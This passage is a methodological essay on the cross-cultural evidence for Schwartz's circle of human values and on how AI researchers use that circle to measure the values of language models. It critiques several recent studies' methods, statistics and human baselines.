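The test is easy to pass, however, because a person has ten chances to match. Collins, Lee and colleagues (2017) report in *Examining the consistency and coherence of values in young children* that the best correlation averaged .61 for Gollan and Witte's adults, compared with .49 expected by chance alone.

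The share of random profiles that would pass can be estimated. Centring leaves ten scores with nine free dimensions, and a wave that can peak anywhere uses two of them. If the scores are random and normally distributed, the probability that the best correlation exceeds $r$ is

$$P = (1-r^2)^{7/2},$$

which is about 37% at the cutoff of .50. The same model gives a chance average of only .43, so if the true figure is .49, the share passing by luck is probably higher.

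A pass rate of 70% could therefore arise when only about 52% of people have organised values, if all of those people pass and 37% of the rest pass by luck.

The test also cannot separate a person's own priorities from those that nearly everyone shares. Borg and Bardi report that 54,673 Europeans in the 2012 ESS rated benevolence, universalism and security highest on average, and stimulation and power lowest. This average order correlates at .78 with the ideal profile for benevolence. Someone who gave the typical European answer to every question would fit the circle better than the average person Gollan and Witte tested.

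The weaker results from Southern and Eastern Europe are also hard to interpret, because weak preferences, careless answers and a different organisation of values would all lower the share of people who match an ideal profile. *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* treats people who match none of the profiles as having erratic preferences. But a rank order doesn't measure how strong preferences are. If someone rates almost everything the same, tiny and unreliable differences decide the order, and that person may match no profile without having conflicting priorities.

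Results from children help to put the adult figures in context, because they show that a majority of a group can reach .50 with little sign of an organised structure. Collins and colleagues gave 329 Australian schoolchildren aged 5 to 12 short animated scenes in sets of five, and asked which scene in each set was most like them and which was least. With this format, the children did not need to read well and could not agree with everything. Their average best correlation was .58. The share reaching .50 was 53% among five-year-olds and 80% among twelve-year-olds, though each of these age groups had only 30 children. The five-year-olds averaged .52, barely above chance.

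### People and values on the same map

Borg, Bardi and Schwartz (2017), in *Does the Value Circle Exist Within Persons or Only Across Persons?*, used unfolding, which places people and values on one map. It tries to place each person closer to the values they consider more important. Unfolding does not assume that the values form a circle, so a circle in the results is evidence that they do.

They analysed five samples, whose sizes Borg and Bardi report:

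| Sample | People | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| British psychology students | 327 | SVS |
| British students of various subjects | 69 | PVQ-40 |
| Representative British sample | 2,261 | PVQ-21 |
| Adults in the United States | 151 | PVQ-40 |
| Iranian students | 75 | PVQ-40, in Farsi |

The values formed a clear circle in all five samples, largely in the predicted order. The researchers concluded that the circle organises the priorities of "almost each individual". That is a stronger result than Gollan and Witte's, but they compared each person with a fixed theoretical circle, whereas unfolding estimates the positions of the values from the sample itself and then measures how well each person fits those positions.

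An unfolding map can also fit well regardless of how people rated the values. The program takes distances as input, so researchers subtract each rating from a constant. Borg and Bardi warn that a very large constant makes all the distances nearly equal. The values then form a ring with the people bunched in the middle, and the fit looks almost perfect for any ratings. Choosing the constant is harder with centred ratings, which the 2017 study used.

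Borg and Bardi therefore repeated the analysis with raw ratings from the same five samples. They needed a third dimension, which mostly reflected how highly each person rated values in general. The values still lay almost entirely on a plane, mostly in the predicted order, so centring probably did not create the circles.

A statistically significant fit is little evidence that the values form a circle. Researchers test the fit by shuffling the ratings many times and checking whether the real ratings fit better than the shuffled ones. A two-dimensional map of the raw ratings from the 69 British students passed this test even though no circle appeared on it. The test shows only that the ratings are not random, so researchers have to check the order of the values separately.

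Unfolding also needs people to differ, so it is not a pure test of individuals either. In the invented population, everyone would stand at one of two points on the map. Each point would be equally far from universalism and security, so the program would have no basis in the ratings for putting one value on the growth side and the other on the protection side. A clear circle therefore requires people who differ on both axes. The Iranian result suggests that some students outside the West do, but a sample of 75 students is weak evidence about the Iranian population.

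Ratings from one occasion also cannot show whether a person who comes to care more about one value comes to care less about its opposite. In four longitudinal studies, psychologists found that conflicting values tended to change in opposite directions and compatible values in the same direction. These findings are more direct evidence for Schwartz's reasoning about trade-offs than a single profile.

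### The people a country may lack

Real populations contain more than two kinds of people. Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt (2016) sorted Europeans into five classes, and their results suggest how a population could lack one of the circle's axes. The class that prized both growth values made up about 20% of people but was missing from some less developed countries.

Adding such a class to the invented population has a large effect. In the new population, 40% of people peak at tradition, 40% at hedonism, and 20% midway between universalism and self-direction. The table shows two correlations before and after the change, with hedonism grouped with openness, as Rudnev and colleagues do.

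| Pair | Without the growth class | With 20% in the growth class |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism and self-direction | −1 | .31 |
| Self-transcendence and openness to change | −1 | −.65 |

One person in five is enough to link universalism and self-direction again, although the broader groups they belong to still look strongly opposed. Studies of the four higher-order values may therefore miss links between individual values. A country could also gain the missing axis simply because more people came to prize growth, without anyone's priorities becoming better organised.

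How far this explains real countries depends on whether the classes are real groups. Researchers find them with latent class analysis, which sorts people so that members of the same class give similar patterns of answers. The results can change with the data and the number of classes. An earlier working paper by the same team, Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt's *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*, sorted 61,299 people from 33 countries into six classes and found all six in every country.

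The largest class in the working paper, 38% of people, had the weakest preferences. The six classes were more evenly mixed in Nordic and Western European countries than in formerly communist and Mediterranean ones. Magun and colleagues suggested that development begins with a few people who adopt the values of more advanced countries. Both analyses fit the idea that poorer European countries have a less varied mix of people, but the claim that some have no growth class depends on the five-class model.

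### What people think the words mean

Psychologists tested the third claim in the UK and Brazil by asking people how similar values are to each other, rather than how important they are. They ran seven studies with 1,086 participants in nine samples. They rotated each resulting map of values to line up with the theoretical circle, then measured the match on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Task | Participants | Match with the theory |
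|---|---|---|
| Rate the similarity of 16 specific values | 109 in the UK | .86 |
| Rate the similarity of the ten basic values | 111 in the UK, 69 in Brazil | .89 and .92 |
| Compare 57 specific values with the ten basic values | 156 in the UK | .80 |
| Compare the 57 values with the four higher-order values | 107 in the UK | .68 |
| Place the 57 values on Schwartz's two original axes | 167 in the UK, 86 in Brazil | .73 and .72 |
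| Sort the 57 values into piles | 129 in the UK | .49 |
| Arrange the 57 values on a screen | 152, nearly all in the UK | .71 |

In both countries, people's judgments of what the values mean broadly matched the circle. But some of the tasks helped participants: the researchers gave them short definitions of the ten basic values, and a summary of Schwartz's theory before asking them to place values on the two axes. The screen task is better evidence because participants arranged the words however they liked. In that study, the same people also rated how important each value was to them, and the map of importance matched the map of meaning at .74.

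Even so, values with similar meanings can differ in importance. In an earlier study by Pakizeh, Gebauer and Maio (2007), people tended to give more similar importance to values they judged more alike. But the correlation between judged similarity and difference in importance was only −.26, so similarity accounted for about 7% of the variation in those differences.

In the pile-sorting task, participants could make as many piles as they wished. The resulting map had one broad dimension instead of a circle, with self-transcendence and conservation at one end and openness and self-enhancement at the other. Surveys of less developed countries have produced the same flattened pattern, but these participants were adults in Britain, where the circle usually fits well.

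The researchers suggest that some people made only a few large piles, so the combined results showed fewer distinctions. If so, coarse sorting can erase the growth–protection axis while leaving the social–person axis in place. The measurement explanation for the misfit depends on a similar effect. People unused to questionnaires might sort portraits into broad social and personal kinds and answer accordingly. But the British participants were judging what words meant, and nobody has shown that the same thing happens when people in poorer countries rate their own values.

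Schooling may affect how people understand the words. On the screen task, 90 of the 152 participants (59%) produced arrangements that individually matched the circle significantly. More educated participants matched it better, with a correlation of .28, while age, gender and participants' own values made no significant difference. The researchers thought more educated people might understand abstract words better, and that the simpler PVQ portraits might remove the effect. They did not test this, and no one in the seven studies came from a low-income country.

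### Flattening and reordering

The findings from less developed countries mainly cast doubt on the claim about differences across people. How much they also cast doubt on the claim about individuals depends on whether the circle is flattened or its values have changed places.

If everyone's priorities follow a perfect wave, a person's score for the value at angle $\theta$ can be written as

$$v(\theta) = x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta,$$

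where $x$ and $y$ are that person's positions on the two axes. The correlations in the population then depend only on how much people vary on $x$ and $y$, and on whether the two are related. Changing these can squeeze the circle into an ellipse, tilt it or reduce it to a line. It can never make two values swap places.

The growth–protection axis can therefore be short even if each person's values follow the circle perfectly and people share an understanding of what the words mean. A short axis contradicts only the claim that people everywhere differ substantially on both axes. Strack and Dobewall reject that claim, and the low variances in Turkey and Slovakia support them.

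Values that change places on the circle are a more serious problem. Once chance is ruled out, either some people's priorities do not follow the circle or the questions mean something different to them. Schwartz and Sagiv found such mismatches in both halves of the same sample. Rudnev and colleagues' data also show a trend that, if it continued into the very poorest countries, would put self-transcendence closer to its opposite, self-enhancement, than to openness. In the wave model, opposite values always correlate at −1, so a mixture of people whose priorities all follow the circle could not produce that result.

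There is much less evidence of reordering than of flattening, and either poor translation or one-item measures could explain some of it. Whether individuals in low-income countries have circular priorities is still largely untested, because the within-person studies covered Europeans, Americans and a small group of Iranian students.

Flattening alone would still be a problem for anyone who uses the circle to explain attitudes. In the invented population of tradition-lovers and hedonists, universalism and security correlate perfectly, so they would have the same correlation with trust in the police, support for immigration or any other attitude. Researchers could not tell from a survey which of the two values was responsible.

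## What the dispute means for measuring the values of AI systems

Psychologists still disagree about how well the circle fits less developed countries, but researchers who apply it to AI mostly treat the question as settled. They mainly study large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text that answer questions in ordinary language. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, call Schwartz's ten values universal. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) describes the framework as extensively validated across cultures, and Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, call it cross-culturally validated.

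How much the weak growth–protection axis matters depends on how researchers use the circle. They use it in four main ways, and each needs different evidence from people.

| Use | What it requires | Whether the human evidence supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| A vocabulary for labelling values | People recognise the values, and labellers apply them consistently | Mostly, though people in some countries do not separate neighbouring values |
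| A check that a model's values hang together | A known pattern for one coherent set of priorities | Partly for Europeans and Americans, hardly at all for low-income countries |
| A two-axis map of a model beside national populations | Known variation along both axes in every population on the map | Not where the growth–protection axis is weak or unmeasured |
| A comparison of average scores across countries | Scalar invariance, and a model that uses the rating scale as people do | Hardly anywhere |

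### Labels without a circle

The dispute matters least when researchers only need names for values. For *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) built 9,261 everyday scenarios from written profiles of social norms in 75 countries. A language model extracted the norms and labelled some of them with Schwartz values, such as humility or tradition. Three people checked samples of the scenarios and on average rated their match with the assigned value 4.53 out of 5.

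The labels were useful. When the researchers told three other models only which value was at stake, the models gave advice that fitted the local norm in 61% to 75% of the 3,495 labelled scenarios. Naming only the country gave 63% to 77%, and giving both added another 8 to 13 points. These results don't depend on where humility lies on the circle. The advice was judged against the country profiles, so nobody's own value ratings were used, although a separate check compared the models' picture of 43 countries with answers to the WVS.

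Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, used the ten values as a checklist. They trained models to answer like WVS respondents in eight countries, including Iraq, Mexico and Thailand, and had pairs of these models negotiate over disputed questions. They then measured the share of the ten values that each model's position expressed in the same way before and after negotiation. This share averaged 56% with their method and 50% with two simpler ones.

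WVS respondents provided a human baseline for each country's answers, but the checklist had no such baseline. The checklist works only if people can tell its ten values apart, and in many European countries Davidov could separate only five to eight of them. A model that drops both power and achievement may therefore lose two points for what people in some countries treat as one change.

A vocabulary of values can also leave out some of what people express. Wu and Piper collected 588 short morals that people wrote after reading plot summaries of novels, using 14 stories in 14 languages. Two language models then labelled these morals, along with morals that models had written for the same stories. GPT-4o assigned none of the ten values to 35.9% of the human morals, compared with only 2.6% of the model-written ones. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 4.8% and 0.1%.

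Both labellers found that the ten values fitted the morals written by models better than those written by people. For example, a Dutch speaker wrote "Fate always finds you", which doesn't clearly match any of the ten. But the size of the gap depends heavily on the labeller, and Wu and Piper may have widened it by replacing about 12% of the human morals because they looked like AI output. The human morals came from people recruited online, with three per story in each language, so they are weak evidence about any one country.

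### Value directions inside a model

Han and colleagues looked for the circle in a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it passes from one layer to the next as it writes. They recorded the activations while the model answered 26,334 questions that real users had put to chatbots. Another model sorted the answers by whether they expressed a given value. The researchers took the difference between the two groups' average activations as a direction for that value.

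They found each direction twice, once with no special instruction and once after telling the model to prioritise the value, and then extracted the component that the two versions shared. These directions affect what a model writes. Adding one to the activations of Qwen2.5-7B while it answered the PVQ in English raised its score for that value by an average of 1.86 points on the six-point scale with the uninstructed version and 2.44 with the instructed one.

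To test for the circle, Han and colleagues reduced the ten shared directions to a flat map, rotated and resized it to match the theoretical circle, and computed $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match. They compared this score with the scores for random directions and for the same map with the value names shuffled.

| Model | Values mapped | Value directions | Random directions | Shuffled names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
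| Qwen2.5-7B | four higher-order | .71 | .56 | .56 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | four higher-order | .60 | .53 | .46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | four higher-order | .64 | .53 | .47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ten basic | .29 | .23 | .17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ten basic | .24 | .24 | .17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ten basic | .25 | .25 | .17 |

With the ten basic values, only Qwen2.5-7B does clearly better than random directions. All three models do better than the shuffled names, which keep the shape of the map and change only the order of the values, so the order is probably not random. But the match is loose. An $R^2$ of .29 corresponds to a correlation of about .54 between the two sets of coordinates. Schwartz and Cieciuch's human groups matched their own average map far more closely, with a mean congruence above .93 on both dimensions.

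The higher figures for the four broad groups say little about the growth–protection axis. Suppose a map has every value in its proper direction but its second axis is only $s$ times as long as the first. For evenly spaced values, its match with a perfect circle is

$$R^2 = \frac{(1+s)^2}{2(1+s^2)}.$$

A single score for the whole map can be high even when one axis is short, so researchers who want to know whether a model has both axes need to report the length of each. The score is .50 with no second axis and .80 when the second axis is a third as long as the first. With the two variances that Strack and Dobewall estimated for Turkey in 2008, the second axis is about .45 times as long as the first, and the score is .87.

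Han and colleagues compared the three models with Schwartz's theory rather than with a human sample, and people only helped to validate the sorting of answers. All three models are small by current standards. Even a perfect match to the circle would show only that a model represents the values in the arrangement Schwartz describes. The model could have learned that arrangement from the meanings of words in human writing. British and Brazilian adults also broadly reproduced the circle when they judged meanings.

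*Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) tests meaning more directly. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The paper reports that embeddings of questionnaire items recover the value dimensions about as well as human answers do. The paper also treats negative correlations between opposing values as essential, whereas Schwartz's theory specifies only the order of the correlations. A method built to produce those negative correlations may therefore match a feature of centred survey data rather than the theory.

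### Simulated populations

A single model has one set of priorities at a time, so researchers who want correlations like those in surveys have to create a population. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) did this by telling each of seven models to imagine being a person who greatly values power, tradition or another of Schwartz's ten values. Each model answered every PVQ-40 question 100 times under each instruction.

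Yehudai and colleagues mixed the ten kinds of simulated people in several proportions, mapped the correlations for each mix and compared each map with a human one. The scores averaged .79 when all ten kinds were equally common. They rose to .83 when the proportions were based on a human study, *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, in which up to 53% of people had no dominant value. Yehudai and colleagues used the model with no instruction to represent those people.

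The score is the same kind of $R^2$ that Han and colleagues used, so we can't tell from .83 whether a simulated population has a growth–protection contrast like Austria's or one like Turkey's. The equal mixture also partly builds in the result, because ten equal groups spread around the circle will differ on both axes if the model follows its instructions. Without the growth and protection groups, the second axis would disappear, as it did in the invented population of tradition-lovers and hedonists.

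Yehudai and colleagues built their human baseline by pooling as many published studies as they could, and they acknowledge that the samples' cultural backgrounds could affect the results. A pooled map is a reasonable target for simulating people in general, but using it to simulate Turks or Ghanaians assumes that their values are related in the same way as everyone else's.

### A test that a missing axis would pass

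*Value Faces* (2026) applied the circle to the values people display in conversation. The researchers adjusted the ratings for each participant and correlated the values across conversations. The average correlation fell steadily with distance around the circle, from .26 for neighbouring values to −.17 for opposite values. Because the data came from the participants' own conversations, this is closer to a test within individuals than most of the survey evidence.

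But averaging all the pairs at a given distance hides the two links where the circle tends to break. The averages still fall in perfect order in the invented population, even though it has no growth–protection axis.

| Steps apart on the ten-value circle | Average correlation with no growth–protection axis |
|---|---|
| 1 | .60 |
| 2 | .20 |
| 3 | −.20 |
| 4 | −.60 |
| 5 | −1.00 |

Eight of the ten neighbouring pairs correlate at 1 and outweigh the other two, universalism with self-direction and security with power, which correlate at −1. A researcher who applied this test to a model's answers could therefore report a well-ordered circle when half of its structure was missing. Reporting those two pairs separately would show the problem.

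### Schwartz's order against other orders

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, asked whether the circle helps a program recognise values in text. Unlike most of the other studies, theirs tested Schwartz's order against alternatives. They trained a classifier on English sentences that people had labelled with the 19 refined values, then added a step that prefers combinations of labels that the circle treats as compatible. For each sentence, this step looks for the set of labels with the highest score:

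$$\sum_k y_k u_k + \tfrac12\sum_{i\neq j} y_i y_j W_{ij}.$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 if the set includes value $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $u_k$ is the strength of the classifier's evidence for that value. $W_{ij}$ is positive for neighbours on the circle, negative for values on opposite sides and zero for other pairs. A sentence can still receive two opposing labels if the evidence for both is strong enough.

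Yeste and Rosso ran the same step with a random circular order and with a pattern based on which labels occurred together in the training data. The table shows accuracy as macro-F1, which penalises both missed labels and false alarms and gives every value equal weight. Lower "circle cost" means the errors fit Schwartz's circle better.

| Final step | Macro-F1 | Circle cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | .2934 | .5634 |
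| Random order | .2935 | .5625 |
| Pattern from the data | .2935 | .5628 |
| Schwartz's order | .2943 | .5480 |

Only Schwartz's order clearly lowered the circle cost, and it did so with all five random starting points. But the researchers calculated that cost from distances on Schwartz's circle, which favors a step that follows the same circle. Accuracy against the human labels is the neutral comparison, and there the differences were tiny and never significant. The experiment was not designed to find a large gain in accuracy, because the rule for choosing settings required accuracy to stay close to its starting level.

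Yeste and Rosso also tried teaching the classifier the circle during training. A random order of the values reduced errors across the circle slightly more than the true order did, and neither order improved accuracy significantly.

The labelled sentences could not have revealed much about which values go together, because only 901 of the 14,569 test sentences expressed more than one value. The annotators judged what each sentence expressed, and a writer mentioning two values in one sentence doesn't show that people who hold one also hold the other. Yeste and Rosso cite an article by Schwartz and Cieciuch for the circle's broad cross-cultural support, but that article also reports that the growth–protection axis fits less well where development is lower.

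### Thirty-five people and twelve models

*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people who had done the same task. Each person sorted 140 moral statements into nine columns, from most to least worth prioritising, with a fixed number of places in each column. Twelve models ranked the same statements from first to last, ten times at each of two randomness settings, and the researchers divided these rankings into the same columns. Because each column had limited places, neither people nor models could agree with everything.

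The human baseline came from 35 people in 22 countries, whom the researchers recruited through their personal networks. Seven lived in China, four in France, two in Morocco and two in Egypt, and 31 were under 35 years old. The researchers found three shared viewpoints, which changed little when they left out any one person. They describe the result as a reference for this sample and set of statements, and do not claim that it is universal.

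They then mapped the statements for people and for each model, and the models' maps barely matched the human one. The highest correlation between aligned coordinates was .37, for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached only .07 at the lower randomness setting, although its rankings hardly changed between runs.

These scores are weak evidence that models organise values differently from people, because the two maps come from different kinds of variation. On the human map, two statements are close if they rank similarly in each of the three viewpoints. On a model's map, they are close if their ranks shift in similar ways when the same model repeats the task. A model could therefore rank every statement as a person would and still have a very different map. Two Qwen models each gave the same ranking every time, so the researchers could not draw maps for them.

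Zheng and colleagues also made a simpler comparison that avoids this problem. They correlated each model's average ranking with the human viewpoint it most resembled. The median correlation was .14 and the highest was .33, so the models' priorities did differ from those of this group. But when they reworded the instructions for GPT-5.1, its average rankings before and after the change correlated at only .10 at one setting and .30 at the other. Some of the gap between models and people may therefore come from the wording of the instructions.

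The statements also cover the circle unevenly. By the researchers' classification, 69 of the 140 fall between openness and self-transcendence, at the growth pole, and only six fall between conservation and self-enhancement, at the protection pole. Concern for equality and justice has 42 statements, while stimulation, humility and power over resources have none. The set can show how someone ranks growth values, but it is poorly suited to measuring growth against protection.

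The sorting rule is also a problem because it required everyone to put eight of the 140 statements in a column defined as "extremely unacceptable", although most of the statements are respectable. In the viewpoint that 22 of the 35 people shared, that column includes the statement that very different pay for the same work is unjust. Those people probably put it there because they had run out of better places for it, not because they find equal pay unacceptable.

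### Where a model stands on two axes

Zhang and colleagues placed their models beside national populations on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which uses two dimensions of culture that differ from Schwartz's. Researchers could easily do the same with Schwartz's axes, but a given position on those axes can mean different things in different countries.

Consider a model that scores one standard deviation above a country's average on both self-transcendence and openness to change. The example is realistic, since Yehudai and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models often put universalism and self-direction above power and tradition. If people's scores are normally distributed and the two values correlate at $r$, the share of people whose combination of scores is at least as unusual as the model's is

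$$P = e^{-1/(1+r)}.$$

The table gives this share for three populations. The correlations come from the earlier formula for the lengths of the two axes.

| Population | Correlation | People above average on both | People at least one standard deviation above average on both | People at least as unusual as the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both axes equally strong | 0 | 25% | 2.5% | 37% |
| Average ESS sample | −.28 | 20% | 1.1% | 25% |
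| Turkey, 2008 | −.67 | 13% | 0.08% | 5% |

In a population where both axes are equally strong, the model is fairly ordinary, because more than a third of people are at least as far from the typical profile. In Turkey, only one person in 20 is that far from it, and fewer than one in 1,000 score as high as the model on both values. The model leans towards growth by about 1.4 standard deviations compared with the first population and 2.4 compared with Turkey's. The Turkish figure is larger because people there differ little on that axis.

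A map with two axes at right angles doesn't show this difference. If the researcher measures each score in standard deviations from the national average, the model appears in the same place in both countries. A model that scored one standard deviation above average on both self-transcendence and conservation would appear just as far from the average on this map. But in Turkey, where those two values would correlate at about .67, 55% of people would be at least as unusual.

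The figure of −.67 is an estimate, and random error and centring would both change the correlation a researcher observes. Researchers therefore have to score the model and the people in exactly the same way, then plot the spread of each country's scores around its average. That spread would be nearly circular where the axes are equally strong, and narrow and tilted in Turkey.

### Average scores

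Comparing a model's average rating with the averages of many countries requires scalar invariance, which no higher-order value reached across the 49 groups Schwartz and Cieciuch studied. For example, if a translation inflates one country's tradition scores by half a point, a model with fixed answers will look half a point less traditional relative to that country than it should.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* has a larger version of this problem. The researchers use language models to label each World Values Survey (WVS) question with whichever of Schwartz's ten values it reflects, and they convert every answer to a score between 0 and 1. Each question counts equally towards every value it reflects, which gives each respondent ten scores. The standard of comparison is the WVS respondents, who include people in many poorer countries. But labels based on a question's wording cannot show whether it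 measures the same value everywhere, and the universalism items in the European Social Survey are known to work differently at different levels of development.

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) uses a better questionnaire but covers a narrower range of countries. It asks language models the same questions that people answered in the eleventh ESS round, including the 21 value portraits. That round covered 29 European countries and Israel. The paper considers people's social background as well as their country, so it does not reduce each nation to one average person.

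It cites two studies on the questionnaire's validity across countries. Davidov and colleagues (2008) found metric invariance, which is not enough for comparing averages, and Bilsky and colleagues (2011) found that Schwartz's circle fits worse in less developed societies. Neither study supports comparing a model's average score with national averages as if scores meant the same thing everywhere.

A model may also use the rating scale differently from people. Centring can remove a general habit of giving high ratings, but not a tendency to rate some kinds of statement higher because they sound more respectable. So even perfect scalar invariance among people would not show that a model's scores are comparable with theirs. Researchers would have to test the model's answers too, for instance by asking about the same value in several ways.

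### Comparing a model with each country's own structure

A defender of the circle can accept nearly all of this, because people can share a vocabulary for values even if the second axis is weak. The invented tradition-lovers and hedonists could all agree on what universalism and self-direction mean, so they would understand a researcher who used those words to describe what a model recommends.

Researchers can compare a model with each country's own averages, spreads and correlations, as in the Turkish example, so they don't need one structure for the whole world. This is practical because a random sample of 1,000 people estimates a correlation to within about .06. To test a simulated population, they could give a model the backgrounds of real respondents from one country and check whether its answers reproduce that country's correlation between self-transcendence and openness.

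*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) compared four models with about 64,000 survey respondents. Among the respondents, income made more difference to life satisfaction in less developed countries, but the models predicted much the same difference everywhere. If models make the same error with values, they might give a simulated Turkish population the value structure of a richer country, though this has yet to be tested.

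Later results were more encouraging. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) compared models' predictions with human data on how strongly inequality in life satisfaction was related to income in each of 65 countries and territories. For six models, the predictions correlated with the human figures at .51 to .79 after the researchers excluded Iraq, whose human figure was extreme. With Iraq included, the correlations were much lower. A model can therefore learn something about how a relation differs between countries and still be badly wrong about one country.

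No one seems to have published the equivalent study of Schwartz's circle with samples from lower-income countries. Zhang and colleagues used WVS answers from Iraq, Mexico and Thailand, but their main tests measured the models' answers and the outcome of negotiations, not the correlations between values. Zheng and colleagues had too few people from any one country to estimate the structure of values there.

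Such a study would also have to take a side in the dispute among psychologists. If development changes how values are related, a country's own correlations are the right standard for a model meant to represent its people. If the axis is weak because respondents agree with most items or understand them differently, a model that matched those correlations would reproduce the questionnaire's faults.
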